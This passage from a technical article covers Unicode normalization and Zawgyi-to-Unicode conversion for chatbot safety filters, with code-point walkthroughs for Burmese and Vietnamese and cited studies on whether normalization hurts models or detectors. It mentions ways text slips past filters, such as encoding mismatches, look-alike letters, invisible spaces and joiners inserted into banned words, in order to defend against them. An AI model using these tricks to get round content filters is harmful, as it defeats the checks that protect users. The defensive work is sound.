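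5. **Give the filter and the model the same text.** Suppose the detector mistakes a harmful request in standard Burmese for Zawgyi. If only the filter receives the converted version, it has to judge garbled text while the model reads the request perfectly. If both receive the converted version, the model probably can't help either. The cost is that a harmless request converted by mistake gets a useless answer.

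Step 5 doesn't suit every service. A programmer might ask a chatbot why two copies of é don't match, but NFC makes them identical before the model sees them, so the model can't find the problem. A coding assistant could give the model the original text and have the filter check both the original and the normalized version.

Blocklists and a classifier's training examples should be normalized and converted in the same way as incoming messages, with one qualification about training discussed below. Carr and colleagues also advise converting Zawgyi in both stored text and new input. Converting each message once, when it arrives, avoids the repeated processing that deterred Facebook from converting text every time someone opened it.

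Normalizing to NFC adds little overhead. Unicode's data files label each code point "yes", "no" or "maybe" according to whether it can appear in NFC text. Using these labels, a program can usually confirm in one quick pass that a message is already in NFC, without copying it. If the message does need converting, the result is never more than three times as long as the original.

Chatbots join pieces of text, such as instructions, earlier messages and the parts of an answer as it arrives, and joining can undo normalization. The program has to normalize after joining, but it only needs to process the characters around the join. Cutting normalized text is safe because any excerpt is still normalized.

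### Two messages, step by step

The Burmese message is စောင့်ပါ ("please wait"). The writer used Zawgyi and typed the tone dot last in its syllable, after the asat.

| Step | Code points |
|---|---|
| Original in Zawgyi | U+1031 1005 102C 1004 1039 1094 1015 102B |
| Replace Zawgyi code points | U+1031 1005 102C 1004 103A 1037 1015 102B |
| Move the vowel sign U+1031 after its consonant | U+1005 1031 102C 1004 103A 1037 1015 102B |
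| Apply NFC | U+1005 1031 102C 1004 1037 103A 1015 102B |

Zawgyi uses U+1094 as one of its code points for the tone dot, but in Unicode it is the Shan digit four. NFC never moves a digit, so applying NFC before conversion would leave the dot where it is. Conversion changes the dot to U+1037, which NFC puts before the asat (U+103A). Some converters may already put them in that order. If the converter doesn't and the program skips NFC after conversion, the message won't match a blocklist entry in NFC.

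This message doesn't need a script-specific rule, but others do. Apple's *Zawgyi my*, a copy of the conversion rules in the ICU library, also replaces the Burmese digit zero with the letter *w* where someone typed the digit by mistake, and removes spaces before combining marks. People who type standard Unicode can make the same mistake, so step 4 should include the digit rule too.

The Vietnamese message is *Đợi* ("wait"), half-composed and with the Icelandic capital Ð by mistake.

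| Step | Code points |
|---|---|
| Original | U+00D0 01A1 0323 0069 |
| Detect Zawgyi | No Myanmar characters, so no change |
| Apply NFC | U+00D0 1EE3 0069 |
| Replace Icelandic Ð with Vietnamese Đ | U+0110 1EE3 0069 |

The last replacement has to come before any conversion to lower case. It should also apply only to Vietnamese text, because it would misspell Icelandic names. Step 4 therefore depends on identifying the language, which is harder for short messages.

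### When the encoding is uncertain

A program can leave a message unclassified when its encoding is uncertain. *Knayi Myanmar Script*, a software package for Burmese text, has an option to use Google's detector with two thresholds. It treats text as Unicode if the probability of Zawgyi is below 0.05, treats it as Zawgyi if the probability is above 0.95, and leaves it undecided in between.

If a text's encoding is unclear and conversion would change the text, the filter can check both readings and act on the higher risk score. Google could similarly search for both versions of a query when its encoding was unclear and made a difference, which was the case for 3% of queries.

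Checking both readings should add few false flags and little extra text to check. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 11% of harmless Burmese messages, as LlamaGuard 3 8B did in the benchmark described earlier, and flags the second reading equally often. Checking both would then wrongly flag at most 22% of the undecided messages. If 3% of all Burmese messages are undecided, the overall rate of false flags rises by at most a third of a percentage point, and the filter has 3% more text to check. But garbled text may get unusual scores, so developers should measure the rate of false flags on harmless messages.

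The model needs a single reading to answer. Once the filter has cleared both readings, the model can use the likelier one or ask the writer what the message means.

Two thresholds don't help when the detector gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as it can with Karen. A cautious service could check both readings of every Myanmar-script message that conversion would change. That doubles the filter's work only for those messages.

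Wrong conversions also matter less in a filter than on a reader's screen, as long as the filter checks the original text too. A filter could keep converting a copy of the text even after a service like Facebook stops converting what people read.

### The dispute over normalization

Gorman and Pinter want developers to apply one normalization form consistently in all models and tools. They argue that any of the four forms will work, that normalization is fast and predictable, and that nearly every modern programming language includes it. Their evidence is the small gain in the Hindi parser's score.

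Van der Goot objects that normalization discards information. If a tokenizer applies NFC, converting text to tokens and back returns the NFC form, even if the writer typed a different form. The original form can also be informative, since it often depends on the writer's keyboard or input program, which differ between groups of people.

He tested this on language classification, which means identifying the language a text is in. His classifier was a simple statistical model that records which sequences of one to five characters occur in a text. It chose among 2,307 languages, with 1,000 texts for each. Accuracy was higher on the original text than on text in NFC in all ten random splits of the data, averaging 91.75% against 91.70%.

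The difference is consistent but tiny, about five more correct answers in 10,000. It is also expected, because the keyboard typically used for a language is a useful clue in this task. The same clue could be harmful in a safety classifier, which might learn to penalize posts typed on one type of keyboard if most of the hateful posts in its training data came from people who used it.

The Hindi result is closer to the problem a filter faces when it has to recognize the same word in two forms. But it comes from one parser and one collection of text with a known mixture of encodings, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot or safety classifier would gain.

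The two results don't conflict in practice if the system keeps the original text. It can identify the language from the original, using whatever clues the encoding provides, and then classify the normalized text for safety.

Van der Goot accepts that normalization sometimes helps, and he suggests a compromise in which only part of the training data is normalized. A model trained this way could still reproduce its input exactly, but he didn't test the idea, and it could fail for rare words that appear in the training data in only one form.

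### Does NFC make a language model worse?

The largest relevant experiment suggests that it doesn't. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 1.27-billion-parameter models with 54 different tokenizers, including three pairs that differed only in whether they applied NFC. The 31 languages tested include Vietnamese, Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, but not Burmese.

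The measure is bits per byte, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model gives each token a probability, and the less likely it thought the actual token, the more bits that token costs:

`Bits per byte = sum of [ −log2 P(token) ] / number of bytes in the original text`

A token with a probability of one half adds one bit to the total, and one with a probability of one quarter adds two. Lower totals are better. The byte count has to come from the original text, because normalization can change it. If a model's total for the decomposed word *Việt* is 12 bits, dividing by the original eight bytes gives 1.5 bits per byte, but dividing by the six bytes left after NFC gives 2.0.

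Retraining a model from different random starting weights also changes its score slightly. For the average over 31 languages, this run-to-run variation had a standard deviation of 0.0012. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and about 95% of such differences fall within two of these larger standard deviations. Meister and colleagues therefore treated a difference as larger than run-to-run variation only if it exceeded roughly 2 × √2 × 0.0012, or 0.0034.

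| Splitting rule | Change in the 31-language average with NFC | Change on held-out text from the training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | −0.0019 | +0.0002 |
| Claude's, reverse-engineered | −0.0036 | −0.0003 |
| GPT-4o's, with digits grouped from the right | −0.0038 | 0.0000 |

NFC lowered the average in all three pairs, but only the last two changes pass the threshold. On the held-out text, which contains much more English, none of the differences exceeds run-to-run variation.

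Even the two larger changes may not be due to NFC. In another pair, the researchers changed only the limit on how many files they used to train the tokenizer, and the average fell by 0.0035, so a trivial change in preparation can have about the same effect as NFC. Training the tokenizer only on English raised the average by 0.0386, about ten times as much.

NFC also has a slight built-in advantage on this measure, because a model with raw input has to predict which form of a letter the writer used. Van der Goot wants to preserve that information, but keeping it doesn't improve the score.

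The experiment is good evidence that NFC doesn't noticeably worsen average results on ordinary text. It can't show how much NFC helps someone who types an unusual form, because the researchers didn't test the same sentences in several forms.

### Normalizing in training or only at use

A filter's developers can normalize the training examples, the messages it receives later, or both. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares all the combinations for a detector of AI-written English. Its main test set includes texts disguised with look-alike letters, invisible spaces and other changes. The table shows how many AI-written texts the detector caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts.

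| Training examples | Text at use | AI-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.5% |

The detector trained on normalized text but run on raw text did worst, catching only 11% of texts with look-alike letters and 1% of those with invisible spaces. The best version caught 97% of both. On three other collections without these alterations, the four versions scored within half a point of one another on average.

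Training on raw text may have helped because the training data contained disguised copies of the same articles. Normalization turned many of these copies back into the original text, and the program then deleted them as duplicates. This cut a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223, a loss of 35%. A detector trained on normalized text therefore had cleaner data but less of it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

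The advantage of training on raw rather than normalized text is also uncertain when both versions of the detector are given normalized text in use. It is only two points, and Mady and colleagues trained each version once. When they trained another version three times, its results on this measure varied by almost 11 points. The 14- to 17-point drop in the worst combination is more convincing.

The advice to train on raw text and normalize only at use doesn't transfer directly to Burmese. The training data behind that advice contained plenty of ordinary English, which resembles the text the classifier received after cleanup. A collection of old Burmese posts might be almost entirely Zawgyi. A classifier trained on it without conversion would receive standard Unicode at use, after training on almost none. It would be better to train on a converted copy of every post, and perhaps keep the Zawgyi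 originals as extra examples in case the encoding detector later misses some Zawgyi.

### Damage from overcleaning

The cleanup program for the English detector deletes every nonspacing mark and every invisible formatting character. That may be acceptable for English, but Mady and colleagues leave open whether their method works in other scripts. In Vietnamese, deleting the marks would merge words, as accent-stripping tokenizers do. *Đợi* ("wait"), *đói* ("hungry") and *đời* ("life") would all become *đoi*, and a blocklist entry for one would match all three.

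The Burmese message would lose its tone dot and asat. Without the asat, the *ng* at the end of the first syllable would regain its built-in vowel and become a separate syllable. Some other Burmese signs would survive because Unicode puts them in a different category, so the result would be neither properly written Burmese nor a consistent simplified spelling.

Deleting invisible characters does similar damage in South Asian languages. Malayalam and Telugu use the zero width non-joiner, and Marathi and Sinhala use the zero width joiner. mT5's vocabulary lacks both characters, so it covers these languages poorly. In Sinhala, for example, the *Sri* in Sri Lanka's name is U+0DC1 U+0DCA U+200D U+0DBB U+0DD3. Without the joiner (U+200D), the word loses its usual joined shape.

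In Marathi, deleting a joiner can change a word's meaning. The words for "ocean" and "valleys" both contain *r* followed by *y*, but the *r* has a different shape in each. One way to store the shape in "valleys" is U+0930 U+094D U+200D, and removing the joiner (U+200D) turns the word into "ocean".

A filter has to handle joiners inserted to break up a banned word. It can remove joiners where they have no purpose, such as between the letters of an English word, and keep them where the script uses them. Where the purpose is unclear, it can check a copy of the text with the joiners removed and leave the original unchanged.

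NFKC needs similar care, because it turns 10⁵ into 105. If a model received the NFKC version of a question about a dose or chemical concentration, it could answer with the wrong quantity. The Unicode Consortium compares NFKC to converting text to upper or lower case, which helps find matching words but can remove part of the meaning. A filter can therefore check an extra NFKC copy of the text to catch circled or full-width letters, while the model receives the NFC version.
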